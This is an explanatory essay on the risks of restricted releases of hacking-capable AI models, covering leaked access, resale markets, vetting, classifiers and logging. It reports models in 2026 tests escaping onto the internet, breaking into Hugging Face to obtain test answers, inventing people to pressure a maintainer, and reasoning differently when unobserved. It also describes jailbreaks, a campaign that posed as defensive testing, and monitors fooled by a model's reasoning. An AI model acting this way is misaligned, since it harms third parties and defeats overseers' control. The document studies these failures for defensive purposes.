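If a product shows the customer only a suggested patch, it works somewhat like a compartment. A developer can also favour professional secret-keepers by admitting security teams before hiring thousands of temporary raters. Hagen's last reason may help most, because Anthropic expected rivals to catch up within a year and so did not need its restriction to hold for decades. If each of 1,000 users has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak each year, the chance of a leak is 39% over six months and 99% over five years.

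### Stolen keys and the Storm-2139 network

The contractor in April had some legitimate access and went beyond it. Outsiders can also get in when a customer loses an API key.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over misuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of a network it calls Storm-2139 collected login details that customers had left publicly exposed. They used these to enter the customers' accounts, altered what the service would do, and resold access with instructions for making harmful images. Microsoft grouped the network's members into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images.

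Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed that February, named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It alleged that they had generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Three other users, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, had gained access unlawfully but did not seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules. These are a plaintiff's allegations, but Microsoft ran the service and could see the traffic.

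The leaks came from customers who mislaid their keys, so p in the formula depends partly on how carefully programmers handle their keys, and it can be high even if they are all loyal. Many people can also use a single lost key. An anonymous tipster told Microsoft's lawyers that one relay had over 3,500 users, but nobody has confirmed that number, and the tipster seems to have been trying to get other members into trouble.

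The court let Microsoft seize a website that the network depended on, and members began blaming each other in their chat channels. This shows that the seizure disrupted the network. Microsoft also presented it as evidence of deterrence, but it doesn't show that the members stopped, and Microsoft cautioned that no disruption is complete in one day.

### The Chinese market in resold Claude access

Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China, so resellers sell access to it there. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who investigated the trade for the newsletter ChinaTalk in May 2026, gives the most detailed account. Chinese developers buy access from what they call transfer stations, servers outside China that pass a customer's requests to Anthropic as if they came from an ordinary account, then send back the answers.

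Buyers typically pay one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, which Qian put at 70–90% below the official price. Operators can offer this discount partly by reselling unused allowances, exploiting business and educational discounts, and splitting one flat-rate subscription between several customers. Some accounts are paid for with stolen credit cards, though Qian could not establish how many. Operators can also keep customers' requests and Claude's answers and sell them, possibly to companies that want material for distillation. Several Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit came from this, but she could not verify that operators do it systematically.

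Some customers do not get Claude at all, because a transfer station can send their requests to a cheaper model and relabel the answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited 17 of these unofficial services, which it calls shadow APIs, and found frequent substitution. Qian cited one result in which a service sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, against 84% for the real model. Sales through resellers therefore overstate how much access has leaked.

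Nobody has a good figure for the size of the market. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quoted an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude. According to *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a Chinese history of Claude account bans, Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its rules, which would be about $1.7–2.3 billion. The history also reports that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year. Both figures suggest a very large problem, but they cover violations of every kind, in every country, and leave out resellers whom Anthropic never caught.

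*Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes reports that large companies, including Ant Group and ByteDance, had used overseas entities and cloud services to get round the ban. The claim about Ant comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the Financial Times, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026).

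An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* said the company used a range of evolving detection systems, including identity checks, and worked to disrupt the networks. Yet in October *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, relayed a report that the market had expanded rapidly. Qian attributes this to a divided supply chain, in which few participants run more than one or two links. When Anthropic bans an account, the people who supply accounts and the people who want them are still there, and a replacement can be running within hours. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cautioned that Qian relied largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, but the prospectus and the later reporting fit her account.

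The Chinese resale market deals in models that Anthropic sells to the public almost everywhere else. A reseller can open thousands of accounts for those models, but would have to get past Anthropic's vetting to open even one for Mythos 5. The market therefore shows that many people will pay for access they are not supposed to have, which gives approved users a reason to sell, but not that restricted models leak at a similar rate. The more widely a developer grants trusted access, the more its restricted model resembles a public one that requires a longer application.

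### Which restricted releases can work

A developer can give a model to about 50 people for a year with a good chance of no leak, even if they are only moderately careful. It can probably do the same with several hundred well-chosen people, or with 1,000 if p is near 0.01%. It can't sensibly give thousands of people at many companies and vendors full use of a model for a year or more and rely on nobody leaking it. That would need a p of about 0.002% or lower, which no developer has shown it can achieve.

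The limit is tighter for people who can copy a model's weights, because a leak of the weights is permanent. If each person had a 0.01% chance of causing a leak each year, only about 210 people could have this access while keeping the risk over five years under 10%.

A developer can still release a model to more people through an interface if it accepts that leaks will happen and ends them quickly. With 5,000 users and a p of 0.1%, it should expect five leaks a year. If each lasts six months, there is a 92% chance at any given moment that at least one outsider is using the model. The chance falls to 17% if each leak lasts two weeks, as the April access did, and to about 1% if each lasts a day. Nearly all of the two weeks in April apparently passed before Anthropic heard about the intrusion, so noticing leaks sooner would help a developer more than closing them faster.

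Even a day may be too long for a model that can write a working exploit overnight. For a very large group, the safer choice is to limit what each user can get from the model. Someone who steals a login to a product that returns only patches can still learn where the flaw is from the patch, but has to build the exploit without the model's help.

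## What a claim of good intent proves

A leak would matter much less if everyone who got in meant no harm. The group that reached Mythos Preview in April told Bloomberg that this was true of its members. Even from a sincere group, the claim is fully reassuring only if five things are true:

- The intruders mean no harm now.
- They won't change their minds.
- Every member of the group is equally harmless.
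- The group can stop anyone else from using its access.
- Nobody in the group will do damage with the model by accident.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Suppose each has a 90% chance of being true if the ones above it are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 95% each, it is 77%. These percentages are illustrative, but someone who is fairly confident in every part of the claim can still be too confident in the whole.

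### Changes of mind, other members and lost access

People can change their minds without becoming malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause a huge explosion. He thought the discovery threatened mankind and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which led Britain to start its own bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. His vow was presumably sincere, but it lasted only until circumstances changed. Someone with access to a restricted model might reconsider for more ordinary reasons, such as losing a job or hearing what a buyer would pay.

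A spokesman for a group can also be wrong about its other members. Bloomberg's source could speak with authority only about his or her own intentions. If each of ten people independently has a 2% chance of being malicious, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them is. With 30 people, the chance is 45%. It could be lower for a close group, because friends tend to resemble each other, but a chat channel for people who hunt for unreleased models isn't necessarily a close group.

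People who mean no harm may also be bad at security, which lets others steal their access. The customers whose keys the Storm-2139 network collected presumably meant no harm. In April the contractor's access had already spread to other people, each with a computer that somebody could break into. A spy who could not pass Anthropic's vetting might find it easier to steal access from a hobbyist who had passed.

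### Why words alone say little

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence should change the estimated probability that a suspicion is true. It compares how often the evidence would turn up if the suspicion were true with how often it would turn up if the suspicion were false. If the two rates are nearly the same, the evidence should barely change the estimate.

Take 1,000 people who have broken into a restricted model, and suppose 10% of them are malicious. Nearly all of them will deny it when somebody asks. Say that 95% of the malicious ones and 99% of the harmless ones claim good intent. That makes 95 malicious people and 891 harmless people, so the chance that someone who makes the claim is malicious is:

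95 / (95 + 891) = 9.6%

The claim lowers the estimated chance of malice from 10% to 9.6%. All of these inputs are illustrative, and the result depends mainly on how close the share of malicious people who make the claim (95%) is to the share of harmless people who do (99%). Refusing to make the claim would be more informative. Only 5 malicious and 9 harmless people would refuse, so the chance of malice among them would be 36%.

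What people did with the model is better evidence. Suppose 95% of harmless intruders but only 20% of malicious ones would leave logs that show no attempt to attack anything. Among the people who claimed good intent, about 846 harmless and 19 malicious intruders would have such logs. If an investigator finds no attempted attack in an intruder's logs, the chance that the intruder is malicious therefore falls to about 2%.

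The table repeats the calculation for investigators who start with more or less suspicion.

| Chance of malice at the start | After a claim of good intent | After the claim and a clean log |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 9.6% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 49% | 17% |

A clean log is less useful if the intruders expected someone to read it. If 80% of malicious intruders were careful enough to leave a clean log, finding one would lower the estimate only from 9.6% to 8.2%. The situation in April was similar. According to its source, the group chose its prompts to avoid notice.

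A log that does contain attacks would not be conclusive either. On the original figures, 76 malicious and about 45 harmless people would have such logs, so the chance of malice would be 63%. Many of the harmless ones would be hobbyists who had heard that the model was good at hacking and wanted to see for themselves.

### Attackers who posed as defenders

Skilled attackers claim good intent when it helps them. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a group using Claude to hack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group presented itself as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing. The claim worked, and Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation by itself. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. That attribution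 and the 80–90% figure come from Anthropic's own investigation, described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

The group chose the cover story that made its requests look normal. A defensive tester has to ask for much the same help as an attacker, whereas someone claiming curiosity would struggle to explain a request to break into a bank. One case can't show what share of malicious users lie about their purpose, but this one gives a reason to expect the share to be high wherever lying gets people something they want.

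That makes logs less useful for judging people who claim to be defenders. Suppose 60% of honest defenders and 80% of attackers send prompts that look like attacks. Finding such prompts would then raise the chance that a user is malicious only from 9.6% to about 12%. It would be more useful to know whether the target's owner agreed to the test, but no conversation with the user can establish that. Claude knew only what the group told it, while a person at Anthropic could have phoned one of the targets. Vetting schemes try to check this kind of thing before anyone gets access.

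### When many well-meaning people decide separately

Even if everyone with a way into a restricted model wants the best for the world, they could still do harm as a group. Bostrom and his co-authors call the reason the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, and each decides alone, the person most optimistic about the step decides for all of them.

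"The Unilateralist's Curse" uses Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, as a historical example of how such a decision can turn out badly. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have brought wild rabbits to Australia but did not. In 1859 Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

The idea comes from what economists call the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that an auction's winner may have paid too much, given what the other bidders thought the item was worth. If the bidders' guesses are right on average, the highest is probably too high.

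The mathematics resembles the calculation for leaks. Let V be the true value of an act to the world, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. Nobody knows V. Each of N people makes an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Bostrom and his co-authors draw the errors from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so nobody is biased and each person is as likely to overestimate V as to underestimate it.

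If V is −1, a person acts wrongly only when their error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The other 84% of the time they correctly hold back. As with leaks, the chance that at least one of N people acts is therefore:

1 − 0.84^N

That is 16% for one person, 58% for five and 97% for twenty. The next table adds acts that are more harmful, again with a standard deviation of 1.

| People who could act | V = −1 | V = −2 | V = −3 |
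|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 3% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 74% |

A small group will usually notice that an act is terrible, but in a group of 1,000, somebody will probably think that even a terrible act is a good idea. That person might give a friend a login, or publish the address of a restricted model in the belief that the public deserves access. Bostrom and colleagues note that journalists face the same problem when they hold sensitive information, because a single outlet can make it public.

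"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that people who could each act alone make themselves less likely to do so. One way is for each person to ask what the act is probably worth if everyone else has considered it and decided against it. In one version of the model, the act's true value is as likely to be positive as negative and varies about as much as people's errors in estimating it. With two people, each should then act only if their estimate of that value is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

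Few people could do this calculation in practice. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) therefore suggest simpler rules that let people keep their own opinion but not act on it alone. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because one person's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Bostrom and his colleagues prefer deferring to laws and customs that already prevent people from acting alone.

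### Objections to the curse

An essay called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who defied the majority have often benefited the world. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. Bostrom and his co-authors had already conceded that it was "not at all clear" that the world would have been better off if people had always followed their principle, and they discussed Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, as a leak that did good. They argued that the curse makes people more likely to act alone, while other forces, such as fear of punishment, make them less likely to. In the past those other forces may have been too strong, in which case the curse helped to correct for them.

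The essay replies that those other forces remain, since people are still reluctant to break with their friends and institutions still punish dissenters. It accepts that some fields, such as weapons technology, call for special caution, but argues that people in such fields already understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals cause little of the harm. A model that can write working exploits plausibly calls for the same caution. But the essay's general point is fair. The curse by itself doesn't show that any particular act is harmful, so somebody has to argue separately that V is negative.

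One reader commented that the model assumes everyone is acting for the common good. The April group did not claim to be, and its source spoke of playing with new AI models, which is a private pleasure. If we add that pleasure to the model, with each person counting their own enjoyment as worth 1 and V at −1, the chance that a single person acts rises from 16% to 50%, and the chance that at least one of five people acts rises from 58% to 97%.

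The model also assumes that people make their errors independently. Members of one chat channel read the same posts and pick up each other's opinions, so twenty of them may amount to only three or four separate judges. If all twenty made exactly the same error, the chance that someone acts would fall back to 16%. The 97% figure is therefore too high for a real group of twenty. For the same reason, their agreement that something is harmless is weaker evidence than twenty independent opinions would be.

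It is also debatable whom an intruder should defer to. Bostrom and his co-authors want decisions to reflect the group's judgement, but Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos Preview, like a group member who gets to decide for everyone because they are the tallest. Having a single decider removes the bias towards acting, but it doesn't correct for that decider's mistakes or interests, and Anthropic profits from the model. This is a good reason to involve outsiders in decisions about access, but letting each outsider overrule the company alone would bring the curse back.

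### How harmless operators caused harm in July 2026

Someone whose intentions stay good and who guards their access carefully can still do damage if the model does something they did not intend. In July 2026 this happened to OpenAI and the AI Security Institute (AISI), and Anthropic discovered that it had been happening in its own tests for months.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used an isolated system and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models got out onto the internet on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to their test, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without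 knowing whose model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) described tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

OpenAI had received warnings. On 27 June its staff traced a security alert to the same kind of test and decided that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July they found that models had taken control of an internal service, which the staff then took offline. They resumed testing on 7 July, and the models were on the internet the next day.

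The news led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in 6 of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data from a company that shared its name with the test's fictional target. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

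AISI had left the internet connection open to make its test realistic, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

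The rates in these cases differed widely: Anthropic's original figure works out at about one run in 23,500, while in AISI's test Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The difference reflects the tests more than the models. Anthropic counted every run, across many tests, in which a model could have reached the internet, while AISI's total covered a single hard challenge that its staff had sometimes set up wrongly. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet. Nobody can use either rate to predict what would happen to an intruder.

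All three organisations had also asked the models to break into something. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Someone who builds simple websites with Mythos Preview, as the April group said it did, probably runs little risk of attacking a stranger. The risk is much greater for a curious person who sets the model a hacking puzzle on a home computer connected to the internet, which is an obvious thing to try with a model famous for hacking. Anthropic had already seen Mythos Preview act recklessly, for example by searching for users' credentials.

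An intruder would also be slower to notice harm and correct it. AISI's security staff raised the alarm about three days after the behaviour began and stopped every run within an hour. OpenAI took 11 days from the first escape to detect suspicious activity, and told Hugging Face the next day. Anthropic took months, and the two victims it reached first had not noticed anything. All three had professional security teams, which a hobbyist lacks. To warn a victim, a hobbyist would also have to confess to the unauthorised access.

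### When a model's own account is unreliable

Anthropic's first explanation for its incidents resembled a claim that its models meant no harm. In July the company wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. The evidence was mostly Claude's written reasoning, in which it often stated that belief. In September Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed.

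By then the company had tested the explanation. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and changed the evidence it was given. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model's answers were more likely to mention possible harm, but it attacked about as often as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its answers were also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see them.

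AISI's researchers ran their own experiments in simulated copies of their test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

The comparison with human intruders is limited because it is hard to say what, if anything, a language model intends. But the investigators faced a similar problem, because they had an innocent explanation and needed to know how far to trust it. They made progress by changing the circumstances and observing the model's behaviour. One of Anthropic's automated monitors relied on the model's reasoning instead, and would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

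### The case for a well-meaning intruder

An intruder who exposes a weakness can do some good. If the outside tip that alerted Anthropic in April concerned the Discord group, as seems likely, the intrusion led the company to close a route that someone much worse could have found. An intruder with no bad intentions can fairly claim some credit for that.

But the benefit comes from the report, not from using the model. Under a custom that security researchers usually call coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it and gives them time to do so before publishing. The finder also does no more than is needed to prove that the flaw exists. OpenAI followed the first part of this custom in July. A day after discovering that its models had taken over the internal service, it told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw they had used.

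By that standard, the April group did badly. One successful request on 7 April would have proved that outsiders could reach Mythos Preview. Instead, the group kept using the model for two weeks and tried to stay unnoticed, while the route stayed open to anyone else who found it. No public account describes the group warning Anthropic directly.

Telling a journalist can be a legitimate way to report a weakness. Companies sometimes ignore private warnings or keep quiet about what they learn from them, and in its first public statement Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that the group had used the model. Without Bloomberg, the public might have waited until August to learn that the restriction had failed on its first day. A source may also have good reason to fear legal action, depending on how far the law protects researchers. But these are reasons to go to the press after warning the company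 or at the same time. An anonymous message to Anthropic would have protected the source about as well and could have allowed the company to close the route two weeks earlier.

None of this excuses the continued use. The source's live demonstration for Bloomberg is the easiest part to defend, because it helped the reporter confirm the story. The two weeks of building websites and trying out other models helped only the group. Telling a journalist while continuing to use the model therefore falls short of responsible reporting, even though it probably led to the fix.

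A prompt report to the developer would also have been much better evidence of good intent than anything the group said. Suppose that 30% of harmless intruders but only 1% of malicious ones would report a weakness within a day. A report in that time would then lower the chance of malice from 9.6% to about 0.4%, and no report would raise it to about 13%. These inputs are illustrative too, but harmless intruders should be much more likely to report, because a malicious intruder who reports the weakness loses the access they came for.

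The source's decision to talk to Bloomberg is also some evidence of intent. A spy who wanted to keep using Mythos Preview would be unlikely to show it to a reporter, so the source probably wasn't a spy, but someone who wanted attention might have done the same. The decision is much weaker evidence about the other people in the channel, who may not have known that one of them was talking to the press.

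## Checking users, watching use and cutting off access

Because a claim of good intent proves little, a developer has to control what people can do with a restricted model without knowing their intentions. If they use it through an interface, the developer can refuse them an account, limit which models the account can reach, block particular requests, keep logs, look for unusual use and close the account. In April, none of these controls stopped the online group until somebody outside Anthropic raised the alarm. The group had help from a contractor with a legitimate account, and most of these controls, though not all, have difficulty stopping that kind of access.

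### Who gets an account

OpenAI and Anthropic both run trusted access schemes for security work. OpenAI's began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak, its range of cybersecurity products. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three. The table is based on OpenAI's guidance for applicants and on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

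| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking patches |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced vulnerability research, authorised security tests |
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities |
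| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits |
| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

Anthropic restricts its Mythos models much less than it did in April. Every tier of its programme includes Mythos 5.2, and an independent researcher with a paid plan can apply for Defense Access and expect an answer in about two days. But Defense Access does not cover building exploits, and Anthropic and the US government together review each application for Specialized Access. OpenAI is more cautious with its newest models. Daybreak Blue users can use GPT-6.2 Astra only with the standard safeguards.

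Individuals who apply to Anthropic for access need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI requires a government ID check and the kind of know-your-customer screening that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Individual members must also sign in with a physical security key that nobody can copy.

Anthropic checks employers using their legal name, address and business registration. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must also show evidence in its own name, such as an accreditation or public credit for finding a vulnerability.

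An applicant's purpose is harder to check. Applicants to both schemes describe their work. Anthropic also asks in-house red teams, which simulate attacks to test their employer's defences, to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test. These checks still rely mostly on the applicant's word. Organisations also only have to attest that they meet many of the security requirements, such as background checks on staff.

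None of these checks verifies intent. A passport shows who someone is, a registration number shows that a company exists, and an old test report shows that its staff have done such work before. A well-prepared spy, or an employee who planned to sell access, could provide all three. Anthropic will consider a small testing firm for Red Team Access if the firm has been registered for a year, advertises its services, employs two certified testers and can produce one recent report or client reference. Anthropic may still refuse, but the state-sponsored group that posed as a security firm in 2025 could probably have met those conditions with some planning. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

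Anthropic also considers risks unrelated to the applicant's intent, so an honest company could still fail verification. The version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that accompanied the October launch lists the risk that someone could compel an organisation to share its access, and describes more caution towards companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

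These checks would have done little to stop the contractor in April, who was a real person doing real evaluation work, and vendors' staff did not apply through such a scheme. Limits on what each account could reach would have helped much more. Anthropic's corporate customers now assign access to particular workspaces or roles, and OpenAI accepts requests for its specialised model GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on an approved list. If the vendor's accounts had needed a separate permission to use Mythos Preview, guessing the model's location would have produced an error message. A list of approved addresses would have stopped the contractor's friends from connecting from home, unless they went through the contractor's machine.

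### Why the same request can come from a defender or an attacker

A classifier can still block a request that reaches a model. It judges what the user asks for, but defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a tool that gets past the password prompts on an Apple computer and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies. Cookies keep people logged in to websites, so a thief could use the tool to take over someone's accounts. A tester hired by a company could use it to show managers what a thief would get from a staff laptop. Only the tester has the laptop owner's permission, and nothing in the request shows whether the user has it.

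Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into benign, ambiguous and harmful. Asking for a chain of exploits is harmful. Asking the model to find vulnerabilities is ambiguous, because it is clearly security work but may be defensive. The classifiers block harmful and ambiguous requests, as well as some that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin.

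The margin allows for the classifiers' mistakes. If the classifiers blocked only requests that looked dangerous, an attacker could get through by slightly disguising a request. With a margin, the request has to look very clearly safe. A jailbreak that fools the classifiers a little will often unlock only responses in the margin, which are unlikely to help an attack. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model and accepted that it would frustrate users.

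Amazon's researchers found a way past the classifiers shortly before export controls shut down both models in June. According to Anthropic, the technique reached only into the margin, and several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

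A later design is meant to reduce such errors by checking suspicious requests twice. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes its use in Claude Opus 5, a publicly available model. A probe checks every request by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. This uses little computation. The probe passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges both the request and the answer. This system diverts requests to a weaker model less often than Fable 5's classifiers do.

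### How well the classifiers work

Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers trigger in under 5% of sessions, but that is an average across all users, most of whom presumably never ask about hacking or biology. The rate can be much higher for people with specialised work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers found a 100% rate of fallback from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8 on one benchmark, ProgramBench. Security professionals have also complained, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

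The evidence on harmful requests is encouraging but comes mainly through Anthropic. Anthropic reported that an unnamed outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning attacks, building exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

Anthropic also tested the safeguards against persistent attacks by building an automated attacker that had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task. It could rewind the conversation and try again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. The company said it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic tasks, which suggests that some jailbreaks on simpler tasks succeeded. Since the AI Security Institute had also made progress towards a universal jailbreak, the classifiers probably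 stop most casual misuse but not every skilled and persistent attacker.

None of these results apply to an intruder who gets into an account with fewer safeguards. Approval is tied to the account, so the intruder gets the same access as its owner. In April that meant a model with no automatic block on hacking requests. Today, someone who broke into a Defense Access account would still face some classifiers, while someone who broke into a Red Team Access account would get help with building exploits.

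The type of account can greatly affect how much hacking help a user gets from OpenAI's models. OpenAI tested how often the models would complete advanced hacking requests, such as developing chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards. For Daybreak Blue users, OpenAI removes the external safeguards that screen requests, but this raised the rate only to 2.0% because the model itself still refused nearly all of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers to Daybreak Red users, completed 95.0%.

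On this test, a thief would gain almost nothing from a stolen Blue account and a great deal from a stolen Red one. Anthropic seems to depend more on its external classifiers. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 but without the cyber safeguards, and it readily builds working exploits.

### Logs and customers' privacy

Logs let a developer find patterns that can't be seen in any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt and hopes that one works. An attacker can also split a job into harmless-looking tasks and spread them across several accounts.

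To catch such patterns, Anthropic began storing prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, starting on 9 June. The rule also applied to business customers who had negotiated zero data retention, under which the developer stores none of their content. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that using one of these models voided such an agreement for that traffic. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations. A small group of reviewers can open one in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it, and each viewing leaves a record that the reviewers cannot alter.

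Many companies still objected, since banks, hospitals and law firms must keep information private. Some organisations that wanted to test Fable 5 withheld their own test questions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular and a real risk to its business, but considered it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

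In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposed a compromise in which customers keep the content on their own infrastructure or hold the only encryption keys to it. Automated systems look for patterns across requests, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out a similar plan, announced at the start of September. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software searches the logs for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any warnings to the customer's own staff. The system is not yet generally available, and in the meantime eligible customers can use the Fable models without any data retention.

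Sending warnings to the customer should work well for stolen logins. A bank's security team can ask an employee whether an odd session was theirs, which Anthropic would struggle to do. Warnings work badly if the person misusing the model is on that security team, or if nobody there reads them. A developer that cannot see the content of the session also has to trust the customer's explanation.

Cloud platforms also limit what the developer can see. When customers use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, any retained data stays with Amazon or Google. Anthropic's verification programme normally requires human review of automated warnings, which Bedrock does not yet support, so for now Anthropic offers the programme on Bedrock only to organisations it has exempted from data retention. This means it has reduced the safeguards for some users whose conversations it cannot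 review, though they are presumably customers it trusts.

A developer may know even less about a vendor's environment. Irregular, an outside testing company, ran the tests in which Claude models attacked three real organisations. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic, Claude's developer, knew that the machines were connected to the internet until additional monitoring revealed it, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

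But customer privacy doesn't explain why Anthropic missed the April group. The vendor was working for Anthropic, which could have required complete logs in the contract.

### What would have raised an alarm in April

Security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told The Verge that Anthropic could "log and track model use", which should have made it possible to stop unauthorised access. Hart (2026) concluded in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating* that the company was not monitoring closely enough. The criticism is fair, but only some kinds of monitoring would have worked.

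Monitoring for hacking would probably not have detected the group. The source said that the group asked for things like simple websites, which someone evaluating models might well ask for too. Checking who was using the model would have been more promising. Anthropic later found that the contractors in its account of the incident had used models their work did not require. So few people had permission to use Mythos Preview during the launch that Anthropic could have compared a list of them with the logs each day. Friends sharing one login might also have connected from several cities at once, or from computers the vendor didn't own.

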